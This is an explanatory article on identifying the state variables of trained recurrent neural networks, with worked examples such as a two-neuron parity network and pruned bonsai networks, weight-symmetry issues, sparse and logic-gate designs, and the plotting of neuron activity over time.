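# Identifying the internal state variables of trained recurrent neural networks

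## What a recurrent network stores, and what it means to identify it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it holds a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, which it carries to the next step. Earlier items can affect later outputs only through this vector. Engineers train such networks on text and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits.

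Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on examples, without assigning a meaning to any entry of the hidden vector. A network that has learned to check whether brackets balance presumably stores something like a count of the open brackets, but we don't know in advance where the count is stored or in what form. Finding it means reverse engineering the network to identify a state variable. A state variable is a quantity computed from the hidden vector. The network updates this quantity using its previous value and the input, and uses it to produce the output.

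### The recurrent update

Write h for the hidden vector before a step, x for the input at that step and h' for the hidden vector afterwards. The simplest recurrent network computes

h' = f(W h + V x + b)

Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. W is a square table of recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly neuron j's current activation feeds into neuron i's next one. V holds the corresponding weights for the inputs, and the bias b adds a constant to each neuron. The function f then acts on each entry separately. Two common choices are ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden vector into the output, usually as a weighted sum of the activations.

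Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace this design to a network that Jeffrey Elman published in 1990. Their version of the update omits the bias, while *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) includes it. The same W, V and b apply at every step, so a correct account of one step covers sequences of any length. More complex designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), add gates that control what the network keeps and overwrites. These networks still compute the next state from the current state and the input, so the same questions arise about them.

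### Why the hidden vector is not itself the answer

Anyone who has the network on a computer can print its hidden vector at every step, but the numbers depend on accidents of training. Swapping two neurons, together with all their weights, changes the hidden vector but not the network's behavior. In a ReLU network, the same is true of doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, call the weights "a complete but poor representation" of the network for this sort of reason, and the description fits the hidden vector too.

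In the easiest case, one neuron stores a state variable. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) examined LSTMs trained on text and found a cell that starts each line at a high value and decays until the line break, in effect counting line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, and some tracked quotations much longer than 100 characters, although training could not directly pass error signals that far. But most units have no clear interpretation, as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) points out, and looking only at the interpretable ones can mislead.

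Often the variable is a direction, a weighted sum of many activations. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) studied a 100-neuron LSTM that had learned to recall the middle item of a sequence. A count of the steps so far would be useful for this task. Predicting the time step from the whole state gave an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.919 from the best single neuron.

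A variable with a few possible values can also appear as a set of clusters that the hidden vector jumps between, or as a joint setting of several neurons. *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs* describes a network, pruned to a handful of weights, that was trained to output −1, −1, 1 in a loop. The author expected three neurons passing values in a circle, but the trained network used two on/off values whose joint settings mark the three positions in the loop.

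The least obvious form is an angle. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) shows that a network can add modulo any number m (keeping only the remainder after division by m) if each input rotates the hidden vector by a suitable amount. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found angles in a network trained on modular addition. Given inputs a and b, that network computes the cosine and sine of a few fixed multiples of each, and by the last step it holds the cosine and sine of the same multiples of a + b. The fit was accurate to within one per cent at both frequencies reported.

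The task does not determine which of these forms a network will use. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) trained 90 networks of 100 neurons each to report whether three integers, flashed at random times, add up to a multiple of 3. In some networks, the activity followed a steady cycle and each integer shifted its timing by a nearly constant amount, so the phase of the cycle represented the running sum. Another network had six resting points arranged in a hexagon and moved around them like a clock hand. Others used a grid of resting points, or a line. In one case, the final hidden vectors formed nine clusters, although the sum has only three possible remainders.

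### Equivalent states and finite automata

Since there are nine clusters for only three remainders, some of the clusters differ in ways that don't affect the task. Two hidden vectors are equivalent states if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Identical vectors are trivially equivalent because the same update acts on both, but very different vectors can also be equivalent.

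The finite automaton is a natural standard for comparison. It has finitely many states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and input symbol. A full specification lists the states, the input symbols, the rule, the starting state and the output for each state. For example, an automaton can track parity by reading a string of zeros and ones and reporting at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd. It needs two states, Even and Odd, which output 0 and 1 respectively. It starts in Even, stays in its current state on a 0 and switches to the other state on a 1. It stores one bit however long the string is, and updates that bit by adding each input modulo 2.

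Trained networks seldom use so few states. van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on short parity strings and found that some could correctly answer on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. When they treated each distinct hidden vector of a 100-neuron ReLU network as a separate state, they obtained an automaton with far more than two states. Merging the equivalent states left exactly the two-state parity automaton. They expect redundant states because, in their theory, training pulls equivalent vectors together only under certain conditions, such as when the strings that lead to them are long enough. Counting distinct hidden vectors can therefore greatly overstate the number of functionally different states.

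### A two-neuron network that tracks parity

The same things happen in a network small enough to run by hand. The parity network has two ReLU neurons, starts at (0, 0) and takes an input x that is 0 or 1:

h1' = ReLU(h1 − 2h2 + x)

h2' = ReLU(h1 − 2h2 + x − 1)

In the general notation, both rows of W are (1, −2), both entries of V are 1, and b is (0, −1). The readout is p = h1 − 2h2. On the input string 1, 0, 1, 1, the network runs as follows.

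| Input x | Ones so far | Hidden vector (h1, h2) | p = h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The last column is the parity of the count at every step. Neither neuron equals the parity on its own. Neuron 1 is 0 or 2 when the count is even and 1 when it is odd. Neuron 2 is 0 both at (0, 0), where the count is even, and at (1, 0), where it is odd. The calculation resembles schoolbook addition. Neuron 1 adds the previous parity to the new input, neuron 2 turns on to mark a carry when that sum reaches 2, and p subtracts twice the carry to leave the remainder.

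The vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1) are equivalent states. Both give p = 0, and from either one, an input of 0 leads to (0, 0) and an input of 1 leads to (1, 0). The network visits three vectors in total, so they make up two states.

### Four demands on a proposed state variable

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of interpreting a network. Analysts can take the network apart and ask what each part does, or they can start with a concept and search for the part that represents it. Both approaches produce hypotheses, and a hypothesis about a state variable must meet four requirements.

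1. Reading: one can compute the variable from the hidden vector.
2. Updating: its next value follows from its present value and the input.
3. Intervention: changing it inside the running network changes later outputs as predicted.
4. Derivation: one can derive its update from the weights.

Variables are easy to decode from hidden vectors, which contain a lot of information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. The LSTM whose state predicts the time step with an R² of 0.998 therefore meets the decoding requirement for a step counter, but that result on its own doesn't meet any of the other requirements.

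The updating requirement rules out some variables that can be read from the network. In the parity network, "neuron 2 is on" can be read exactly. But when neuron 2 is off and the next input is 1, it stays off if the state is (0, 0) and comes on if the state is (1, 0). Its next value depends on something besides its current value and the input, so it cannot be a state variable on its own, though it may be part of one.

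A subtler incorrect candidate is the rule "the count is odd exactly when neuron 1 equals 1". This rule is right about every vector the network visits, and since it agrees with parity there, it also meets the updating demand. Under the rule, the values 0 and 2 in neuron 1 both stand for "even", so exchanging one for the other should change nothing. We can test this by copying the value 2 from neuron 1 of a run that has reached (2, 1) into neuron 1 of a run that has reached (0, 0). The second run's vector becomes (2, 0), and its readout jumps from 0 to 2. If the next input is 1, the network moves to (3, 2), with a readout of −1 where the correct answer is 1. The rule's prediction therefore fails, whereas the formula p = h1 − 2h2, put through the network's own update, correctly predicts both readouts, 2 and −1.

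A defender of the neuron 1 rule might protest that (2, 0) never occurs in ordinary running and that the test is unfair. The objection has some force, and it comes up with trained networks too. Here the weights answer it. Both rows of W are (1, −2), so the old hidden vector enters the update only as h1 − 2h2, and no part of the network responds to neuron 1 separately. Writing s for p + x, the new value is

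p' = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1)

which is 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2. That is addition modulo 2. Because the starting value is 0 and every step follows the same rule, the network is correct on every string of zeros and ones, of any length, and no quantity of test runs could establish as much.

Derivation also helps to show what a component does when intervention shows only that it matters. Hu and colleagues make this distinction because several accounts of a component may predict the same damage from removing it, and the rest of the network sometimes compensates for the loss. The demand is therefore for outputs that change *as predicted*, since a change alone is weak evidence.

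Derivation is the hardest of the four to meet outside toy examples, though parts of trained networks allow it. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models that the Alignment Research Center released in 2026, includes a 16-neuron network that locates the second-largest number in a list. The researchers used its weights to show by induction that one neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all of those were negative), and that adding a second neuron's value gives the maximum with the latest number included. Trained weights are never as clean as 1 and −2, and small errors can build up from step to step, so measurements on the running network are still needed to check that it keeps using the derived variable.

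Each technique for analysing trained networks addresses one or more of these demands. Plots of activity over time and probes (simple models trained to predict a proposed variable from the hidden vector) address reading. Sorting hidden vectors into discrete states, or studying how they change when the input is held constant, mainly addresses updating. Swapping values between runs tests intervention. Simplifying the weights and drawing them as a graph prepares for derivation.

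### How the field developed

Researchers began extracting finite automata from recurrent networks around 1990; van Rossem and Saxe cite Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1989) and Giles and colleagues (1992). In 1991 Elman plotted the paths that hidden vectors follow as a network reads a sentence, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). During the 2010s many researchers turned to dynamical-systems analysis, which Sussillo and Barak set out in 2013 and which starts from the hidden vectors that the update leaves unchanged. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because a network may have hundreds of neurons, too many to analyse one by one, while its activity largely stays within a few dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists results that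 include networks that add up evidence along a line and networks for arm movements whose activity rotates much as it does in the motor cortex of primates. The name "mechanistic interpretability" came later, with research on image models and then on transformers, the design behind today's large language models, but Barez and colleagues count the early automaton work as part of that field's history. Complete accounts are still rare, even for tiny networks. In 2026 ARC reported that the largest of its models it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that despite substantial effort it did not fully understand the 16-neuron network, which has 432.

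## Simplifying the weights and drawing the connectivity graph

An obvious first step with a network of several hundred parameters is to delete the weights close to zero and draw the rest as a connectivity graph. The graph has a node for each neuron and an arrow from neuron j to neuron i wherever the recurrent weight W_ij was kept. When only a few arrows remain, following them can reveal how the network works. Deciding which weights to delete is difficult because a weight's size depends partly on choices that don't affect the network's behavior.

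### Different weights, same behavior

In a ReLU network, the scale of each neuron is arbitrary. For any positive number d, ReLU(dz) = d ReLU(z). So if neuron i's incoming weights and bias all grow by a factor d_i, its activation grows by the same factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by d_i leaves the rest of the network as it was. Doing this to every neuron at once turns each recurrent weight W_ij into

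d_i W_ij / d_j

Rescaling neuron i multiplies its input weights, bias and starting value by d_i and divides its readout weight by d_i. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) gives this result for ReLU recurrent networks, and Stock, Harvey and colleagues prove it for continuous-time networks in *Synaptic balancing* (2021).

The parity network shows how much damage this can do. Scaling its second neuron up by 100 gives

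h1' = ReLU(h1 − 0.02 h2 + x)

h2' = ReLU(100 h1 − 2 h2 + 100x − 100)

with the readout p = h1 − 0.02 h2. The outputs are the same as before on every string. But anyone who now deletes all weights smaller than 0.05 removes both copies of −0.02. Neuron 1 then computes h1 + x, and the network reports how many ones it has seen instead of whether that number is odd.

Rescaling leaves some quantities unchanged. A neuron's connection to itself is multiplied and divided by the same factor, so its weight stays the same. The product of the weights around any loop also stays the same, because each neuron's factor multiplies one weight in the loop and divides another. For the loop between the two parity neurons, the product is −2 in both the original (1 × −2) and the rescaled version (100 × −0.02). Stock and colleagues point out that rescaling also preserves signs and zeros, so the full wiring diagram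 is the same in both versions. The drawing depends on scale only when a threshold is used to choose which connections to show.

One way around this problem is to compare each weight's typical contribution, W_ij times the usual activation of neuron j, with the total input to neuron i, since rescaling cancels out of that ratio. Another, used by Stock and colleagues, is to rescale the whole network until each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights balance. They also prove that a broad class of networks approaches this balance on its own when training penalises large weights, so weight sizes in such networks are more trustworthy than in the example above.

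A network whose update is linear, with no function f at all, has far more freedom. Suppose that h' = W h + V x and the output is C h. For any invertible table T, define a new hidden vector g = T h. Substituting gives

g' = (T W T⁻¹) g + (T V) x

with the output C T⁻¹ g. The two networks have identical outputs, but their graphs may look nothing alike. Take two neurons that each keep a fading total of the inputs, h1' = 0.9 h1 + x and h2' = 0.5 h2 + x. The graph is two separate self-loops. Now store the sum and the difference of the two totals instead:

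g1' = 0.7 g1 + 0.2 g2 + 2x

g2' = 0.2 g1 + 0.7 g2

Here every neuron feeds every other, but the computation is the same. W has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 in both drawings. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular combination of neurons shrinks at each step, and together they describe the network's memory better than either drawing. For a linear update, one therefore has to choose a basis for the graph to be meaningful. Systems such as MIPS, which extracts programs from trained networks, automate that choice by putting the weights into standard forms.

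A curved activation function removes most of this freedom. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag consider networks without biases whose activation function is odd and levels off at both ends, as tanh does. Apart from exceptional cases, two such networks that produce the same outputs for every input sequence have the same weights, up to reordering the neurons and reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of some of them. A ten-neuron network has about 3.7 billion such variants, but their connectivity graphs differ only in labels and signs. Reversing a neuron flips the signs of two arrows in any loop that includes other neurons, so the loop's overall sign stays the same.

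That theorem applies to networks that agree exactly on every input, but networks trained on the same task agree only roughly, and only on inputs like those in training. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 networks in each condition. When they made a task harder, the networks' activity over time became more alike while their recurrent weights became less alike. Their measure of weight distance allows for reordering but not for reversed signs, so it may overstate the differences somewhat. Still, a graph drawn from one trained network is evidence about that network, and others that perform equally well may be wired differently.

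### Growing a bonsai network

Casey Primozic trained small recurrent networks, which he calls bonsai networks, so that a person could read their graphs. The network that repeats −1, −1, 1 with two on/off values is a bonsai network.

Primozic began with the activation function. The output of an ordinary ReLU or tanh neuron never falls as its weighted sum increases, so one such neuron can't compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. For example, if on is 1, off is −1 and both weights are 1, the possible sums are −2, 0 and 2, and the neuron would have to be on at 0 and off at −2 and 2. Primozic's function rises and falls, like one period of a flattened sine wave. As he explains in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, one neuron with this function can compute any logical function of two inputs and some functions of three.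 One node of the graph can therefore replace a small group of ordinary neurons. He also gave the output and the next state separate neurons, so that every neuron in the graph adds up its weighted inputs, adds a bias and applies the same function.

The next ingredient is a regulariser, an extra cost that training tries to reduce along with the errors. The usual choice for removing weights charges each one in proportion to its size. That suited Primozic badly, because his logic gates need fairly large weights, and he had no reason to prefer a weight of 0.1 to one of 1.5. With the default settings in his code, each weight w instead costs

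0.1 [tanh(100(|w| − 0.1)) + 1] + 0.001 |w|

before averaging over all the weights. A weight of zero costs nothing. A weight of 0.2 costs 0.2002 and a weight of 1.5 costs 0.2015, whereas a proportional penalty would charge the larger one seven and a half times as much. The small last term is there because the rest of the curve is almost flat on both sides of the step. Training moves weights by following slopes, and without that term it would have almost nothing to follow.

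Primozic also trained the initial hidden vector. This vector is usually set to zero, but the neurons mostly output −1 or 1, so the network may need extra weights to distinguish the first step from the others. A learned starting value is a constant, so it adds nothing to the graph.

With all this in place, the networks solved their tasks perfectly after roughly 5 to 15 minutes of training, but their graphs were still too tangled to follow. Primozic then left one run going for several hours. The error stayed close to zero, while the regularisation penalty was flat for thousands of batches and then suddenly fell as the network found a much sparser solution. He compares this to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to generalise much later, though he isn't sure that the cause is the same. In the online discussion *growing bonsai networks with rnns*,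 he adds that he lowers the regularisation over time and reruns training many times until he gets a good starting point. The graphs he shows are therefore picked from many attempts and may not be typical. A commenter there recommended a nearly opposite approach, which is to train a large network without regularisation and prune it afterwards.

Primozic turns the trained weights into a graph in three more stages. First he deletes every weight below a threshold and runs the graph on random inputs for tens of thousands of steps. He keeps the highest threshold at which the graph still gives correct answers, and does the same with the biases. Then he rounds the remaining numbers as coarsely as he can while the graph still passes the same test. Rounding makes a gate easier to recognise, though it removes no arrows. Finally he traces the arrows backwards from the output and deletes every node he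 doesn't reach, since a node with no path to the output cannot affect it. Most of the networks lost more than 90% of their weights.

Testing the graph is a better guide to whether a weight matters than the weight's size. But the test covers only the behavior that random inputs trigger. A machine with three or four states will pass through all of them thousands of times. A counter is riskier because its extreme values may come up rarely, so a weight that matters only at those values could be removed without the test showing any error.

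### Reading the arrows

Information takes one time step to cross a recurrent arrow, so the shape of the graph limits what the network can remember. A few patterns are common in these graphs.

| Pattern | Example | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | a' = x, b' = a | Delay line: b holds the input from one step earlier than a |
| Self-loop that levels off | a' = tanh(2a + x) | Latch: with no input, a stays near 0.96 or −0.96 until a strong input flips it |
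| Self-loop of weight 1, no levelling off | a' = a + x | Counter: a holds the sum of all inputs |
| Mutual loop with one negative arrow | a' = −b, b' = a | Oscillator: a and b return to their starting values every four steps |

Biologists read diagrams of gene networks in a similar way. A loop is positive if it has an even number of negative arrows, and negative otherwise. According to *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009), a network can have several stable states only if it has a positive loop, and can keep oscillating only if it has a negative loop. These results concern networks whose elements take a finite set of values and change one at a time. The condition on stable states also holds for networks that update all at once, because a state that no single update changes is also unchanged by a joint update. The condition on oscillation does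 not carry over. If a' = b and b' = a, the pair (1, −1) alternates with (−1, 1) forever, even though both arrows are positive.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A network whose graph has a positive loop may still have only one stable state, depending on the sizes of the weights. In *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks*, Curto, Langdon and Morrison (2019) worked out how much the graph alone determines in one family of continuous-time ReLU networks. Every neuron in these networks inhibits every other, and an arrow in the graph marks inhibition below a certain strength. Of the 218 possible graphs on four neurons, only 13 determine which sets of neurons can be active together at a fixed point, a state the network stays in under constant input. In one of their examples, changing two weights from −0.999 to −0.9 leaves the graph unchanged but eliminates a repeating cycle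 of activity, so every run ends in the same resting state.

Missing arrows support firmer conclusions than arrows that are present. If a graph has no loops, the longest path through its state neurons limits how far back the network's memory can reach, whatever the weights are. If there is a loop, the graph only suggests what to look for, and one has to work through the arithmetic to find out what the loop does.

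### Four small graphs

In Primozic's simplest example, the network outputs the input from two steps earlier. Its graph is a chain of the kind shown in the table, so the state variables are the last two inputs. The signal changes sign a couple of times along the chain and ends with its original sign, so one of those inputs may be stored with its sign reversed.

The network that repeats −1, −1, 1 has no input, so its behavior comes entirely from its loops. It stores two values, S0 and S1, which have learned starting values of 1 and −1. At each step, the network outputs S1. It then sets S0 to 1 if the old values were equal and −1 if they differed, and sets S1 to the negative of the old S0.

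| Step | S0, S1 | Output | Next S0, S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1 | −1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, −1 |

After the third step, the network returns to its starting state. The two values together determine what comes next, but neither is a state variable on its own. For example, S0 is 1 at steps 1 and 3, but it is followed by −1 after step 1 and by 1 after step 3. Two on/off values allow a fourth combination, −1 and 1, which the network never reaches. Under the same rule, this combination leads back to itself, so a network that started there would output 1 forever. The learned starting values are therefore part of the algorithm, even though they don't appear as arrows.

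In the next task, an input of 1 turns the output on and keeps it on for two more steps. Primozic found that the pruned graph computes, in logical terms,

output = (not S0) or S1 or input

new S0 = not input

new S1 = not (S0 or input)

with S0 starting as true and S1 as false. The next S0 depends only on the input, and the next S1 only on S0 and the input, so the graph has no loops and nothing older than two steps can matter. Working through the cases shows that only three combinations ever occur. They act as a countdown. An input of 1 sets it to two, each input of −1 takes off one until it reaches zero, and the output is on whenever the input is 1 or the countdown is above zero. A plain delay line would need four combinations to store the last two inputs. This network makes do with three because it doesn't distinguish "1 and then 1" from "−1 and then 1". Those two histories give the same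 outputs ever after, so they lead to equivalent states, and here training merged them. The formulas also settle a case that the task description leaves slightly open: a second 1 during the countdown restarts it.

The bracket matcher is harder to read. It receives brackets one at a time and outputs 1 whenever every open bracket has been closed. Primozic trained it only on valid strings with limited nesting. A finite automaton for this task needs another state for every extra level of nesting, but the trained network uses one neuron as a counter. An opening bracket lowers the counter by 0.04 and a closing bracket raises it by 0.04. The steps have to be small because the neuron can only add accurately in the middle part of its activation function, which runs from −1 to 1 and has room for at most 50 steps. Primozic had to adjust the function's shape to make this work.

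A second neuron in the same network alternates between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step. The output neuron combines it with the counter, and Primozic says he isn't entirely sure why it is needed. One possible explanation is that brackets can only balance after an even number of symbols. On even steps the depth is 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the counter's value for the nearest unbalanced depth is 0.08 from its value for balanced brackets, instead of 0.04. Using the oscillator to rule out odd steps would therefore double the margin for the output neuron's threshold. If so, reversing the oscillator in a running network should cause mistakes at a depth of one, but this hasn't been tested.

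Primozic was less successful with bigger tasks. He could understand only part of a network that switches between four logic gates, and a network meant to imitate a miniature processor failed to learn at all.

### When neurons are the wrong nodes

Pruning works only if the network's variables correspond to individual neurons, and in the parity network they don't. Its four recurrent weights are 1, −2, 1 and −2. None is small, and deleting any one makes the network give a wrong answer on some string of three symbols or fewer. The connectivity graph therefore has a self-loop on each neuron and an arrow in each direction between them, as does the graph of every fully connected two-neuron network, whatever the network computes.

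The graph is useful when its node is p = h1 − 2h2, because the update uses the old hidden vector only through p. The network is then a single node with a self-loop and one arrow from the input. When the input is 0, p keeps its value, so the loop acts as a latch. When the input is 1, p becomes 1 − p, so the loop acts as an oscillator. No single sign on the loop can show both behaviors, so the drawing needs the formula alongside it.

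Finding p requires noticing that the rows of W are multiples of one another. In a trained network this would be only approximately true, and low-rank factorisation is the general method for finding a few combinations of neurons that carry most of the recurrent influence. Sparse training avoids the need for this search by favouring networks in which each variable has its own neuron.

### Training for readability or analysing what is there

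One drawback of training a network to be readable is that the result may not be the network people wanted to understand. A commenter on Primozic's work wrote that the special activation function "almost feels like cheating", because a network should learn useful structures on its own before anyone tries to interpret them.

In earlier work on binary addition, Primozic trained a feedforward network, one without recurrence, to add two eight-bit numbers with only 422 parameters, using his logic-friendly activation function in the first layer. To make the weights legible, he repeatedly rounded those that were close to values such as 1, 0.5 or −0.25 and let training adjust to the change. The weights roughly doubled from one binary digit to the next, so a single neuron's weighted sum represented all or part of the sum of the two numbers as one continuous quantity. The wavy activation function then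 turned that quantity into signals that rise and fall at the rates at which binary digits flip. The network did not build the chain of logic gates that Primozic had expected, the kind a computer chip uses, even though the activation function was designed for logic gates. The solution did depend on the function's shape, and the network worked in much the same way when he substituted a sine wave. The activation function seems to have affected which algorithm was easy to learn without fully determining which one the network learned.

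Larger experiments with transformers give a better idea of the benefits and drawbacks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest entries of each weight table after every training step, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks involving Python code, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

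One of their tasks was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on its nesting. Unlike the bonsai counter, a transformer doesn't carry a running total from step to step, so this model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and then applies a threshold. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed on them too, which suggests that the finding is not peculiar to the readable model. However, the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

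They also tried to link the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, produced a weaker effect.

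Making weights sparse doesn't guarantee that they can be understood. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write a short description of when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new data. The descriptions passed for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformers, compared with 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones, so most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lacked one that passed. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

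For recurrent networks, Huang and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty made separately trained networks more alike in their weights, their activity and their behavior on longer inputs. The penalty shrinks all the weights, which automatically accounts for some of the change in them, but not for the rest of the results. Sparse training is therefore useful for studying how a task can be solved, because the answer is less likely to depend on chance in a single training run. It is less useful for explaining a particular network already in use, which has to be analysed as it is or linked to a readable network by tests like those of Gao and colleagues.

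### Three-valued weights and logic circuits

A more radical proposal is to make the whole network a logic circuit. *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests building language models as recurrent networks in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every activation is on or off. Each neuron counts the active inputs with weight 1, subtracts the number with weight −1, and compares the result with a threshold. Standard logic gates can do this exactly, so the network is a finite automaton made of gates, and software for simplifying such circuits already exists. Engineers could also apply SAT solvers, programs that either find an input that makes a logical statement true or prove that there isn't one. One of the four demands on a state variable is that it can be derived from the weights, and this design would make that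 derivation exact, with no small numbers to neglect and no rounding errors to build up.

Commenters agreed that recurrent networks have advantages for interpretation but doubted the rest of the proposal. One objected that a network with such coarse weights would need many more neurons to match the best models, and would be no easier to interpret. Charlie Steiner attributed the need for more neurons to superposition, in which networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other, and coarser weights and activations make that interference harder to limit. Another commenter guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights, but thought this could be an advantage if each weight then did fewer things.

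The author replied that weights are the wrong thing to count. Most would be zero and could be removed, and simplifying the logic would remove more, so a network with more weights might end up with fewer gates. The author also suspected that the simplified circuit would separate into nearly independent modules, but admitted having no solid argument for this.

Later work supports some of this. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024) describes language models with three-valued weights and a recurrent layer in place of attention, so it is possible to train something close to what the post proposed. However, their activations are not on/off values, so the conversion to logic gates remains undone. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) measured a version with 370 million parameters and found that about 35% of its weights were zero, close to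 what one would expect if the three values were equally common. Three-valued weights alone therefore don't guarantee that most weights are zero, but training in that case did not aim for zeros, and a penalty like Primozic's might produce many more.

Recurrent networks may also lose more accuracy than transformers when their weights are restricted to a few values. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared very small language models, of around 60,000 parameters, and found that the loss of accuracy from three-valued weights shrank with longer training in transformers but not in recurrent models. The comparison is shaky because the two designs had different shares of their weights rounded and the three-valued baseline was not tuned. Primozic hoped for whole-number weights throughout his networks. Many neurons developed them on their own, but he couldn't get entire networks to do so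 except on very simple tasks.

Researchers can also train logic gates directly instead of converting a network afterwards. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) did this for a recurrent network that translates English into German. Am8ryllis, who made the original proposal, has built a fairly small recurrent language model that reads text byte by byte and consists entirely of logic gates. *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies* describes this model and some unfinished tools for simplifying it. The original dispute was about whether the simplified circuit is small or splits into modules, and those comments don't yet report an answer. Am8ryllis now calls the logic form "differently difficult" and is not certain that it is easier to interpret.

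Vaniver, another forum member, doubted that any format could make a language model simple. A network that predicts text well has to encode much of what makes text predictable, and that is complicated in any format. Primozic's small graphs are readable partly because the tasks he chose can be done with a few bits or a single counter.

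## Reading neuron activity over time with a logic analyser

Casey Primozic's largest successful network switches between four logic gates, and its graph has too many arrows to follow by eye, even after pruning. To see how the network remembers which gate to use, he added to the graph a logic analyser, which plots the nodes' values over time. Plots like these help show which variables one can read from the hidden vector, and often suggest how those variables update.

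### From circuits to neurons

An electronic logic analyser records many signals from a digital circuit and draws them one above another on a shared time axis. Engineers began to need one in the 1960s, when integrated circuits appeared, because a fault might depend on the relative timing of many signals and their oscilloscopes could show only a few at once. Hewlett-Packard introduced a twelve-channel model in 1974. The user can set a trigger, such as one signal switching on, to capture the moment of interest. Analysers can also take readings in step with the circuit's own clock, and some compare a new recording with an earlier one.

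All of these features carry over to recurrent networks. The time step acts as the clock, and each neuron supplies one trace. Plotting the inputs and outputs on the same time axis shows which input each change follows. Setting a trigger corresponds to aligning many runs at the same event, such as the arrival of a certain word, and averaging them. Comparing recordings corresponds to running the network with and without one input and plotting the difference. The main difference from a logic analyser is that a neuron can take any value in a range, so its trace may be a smooth curve instead of a row of ones and zeros.

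Recording everything is not enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They recorded all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up three video games. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five they show have no direct role in setting it. They suspect that the relationship came from differences between stages of the game. They also damaged transistors one at a time, and argue that this would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The same reasoning applies to traces, because a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so many unrelated signals rise and fall together.

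### Choosing inputs and sorting the traces

With a trained network, one can choose inputs that isolate a single event. Useful inputs include one pulse followed by silence, two pulses with a varying gap, one control bit toggled while the other inputs stay fixed, and a very long silence. Silence means the input that the task treats as "nothing happened", which is −1 in Primozic's networks. The forum commenter martin keane used such inputs on one of ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number in a list. Setting every input except the largest to zero showed how the network responds to a single pulse, and keeping the largest two made its oscillating parts easier to see.

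The next step is to plot every neuron and discard traces that never change or that copy another trace, even if the copy is upside down, stretched or shifted by a constant. One can then label each remaining trace by its response to pulses.

| Label | One pulse, then silence | A second identical pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Latch | Jumps to a new value and stays there | Stays there or jumps back |
| Counter | Moves by one step and stays there | Moves by another step |
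| Delay | Repeats the pulse a fixed number of steps later | Repeats that pulse too |
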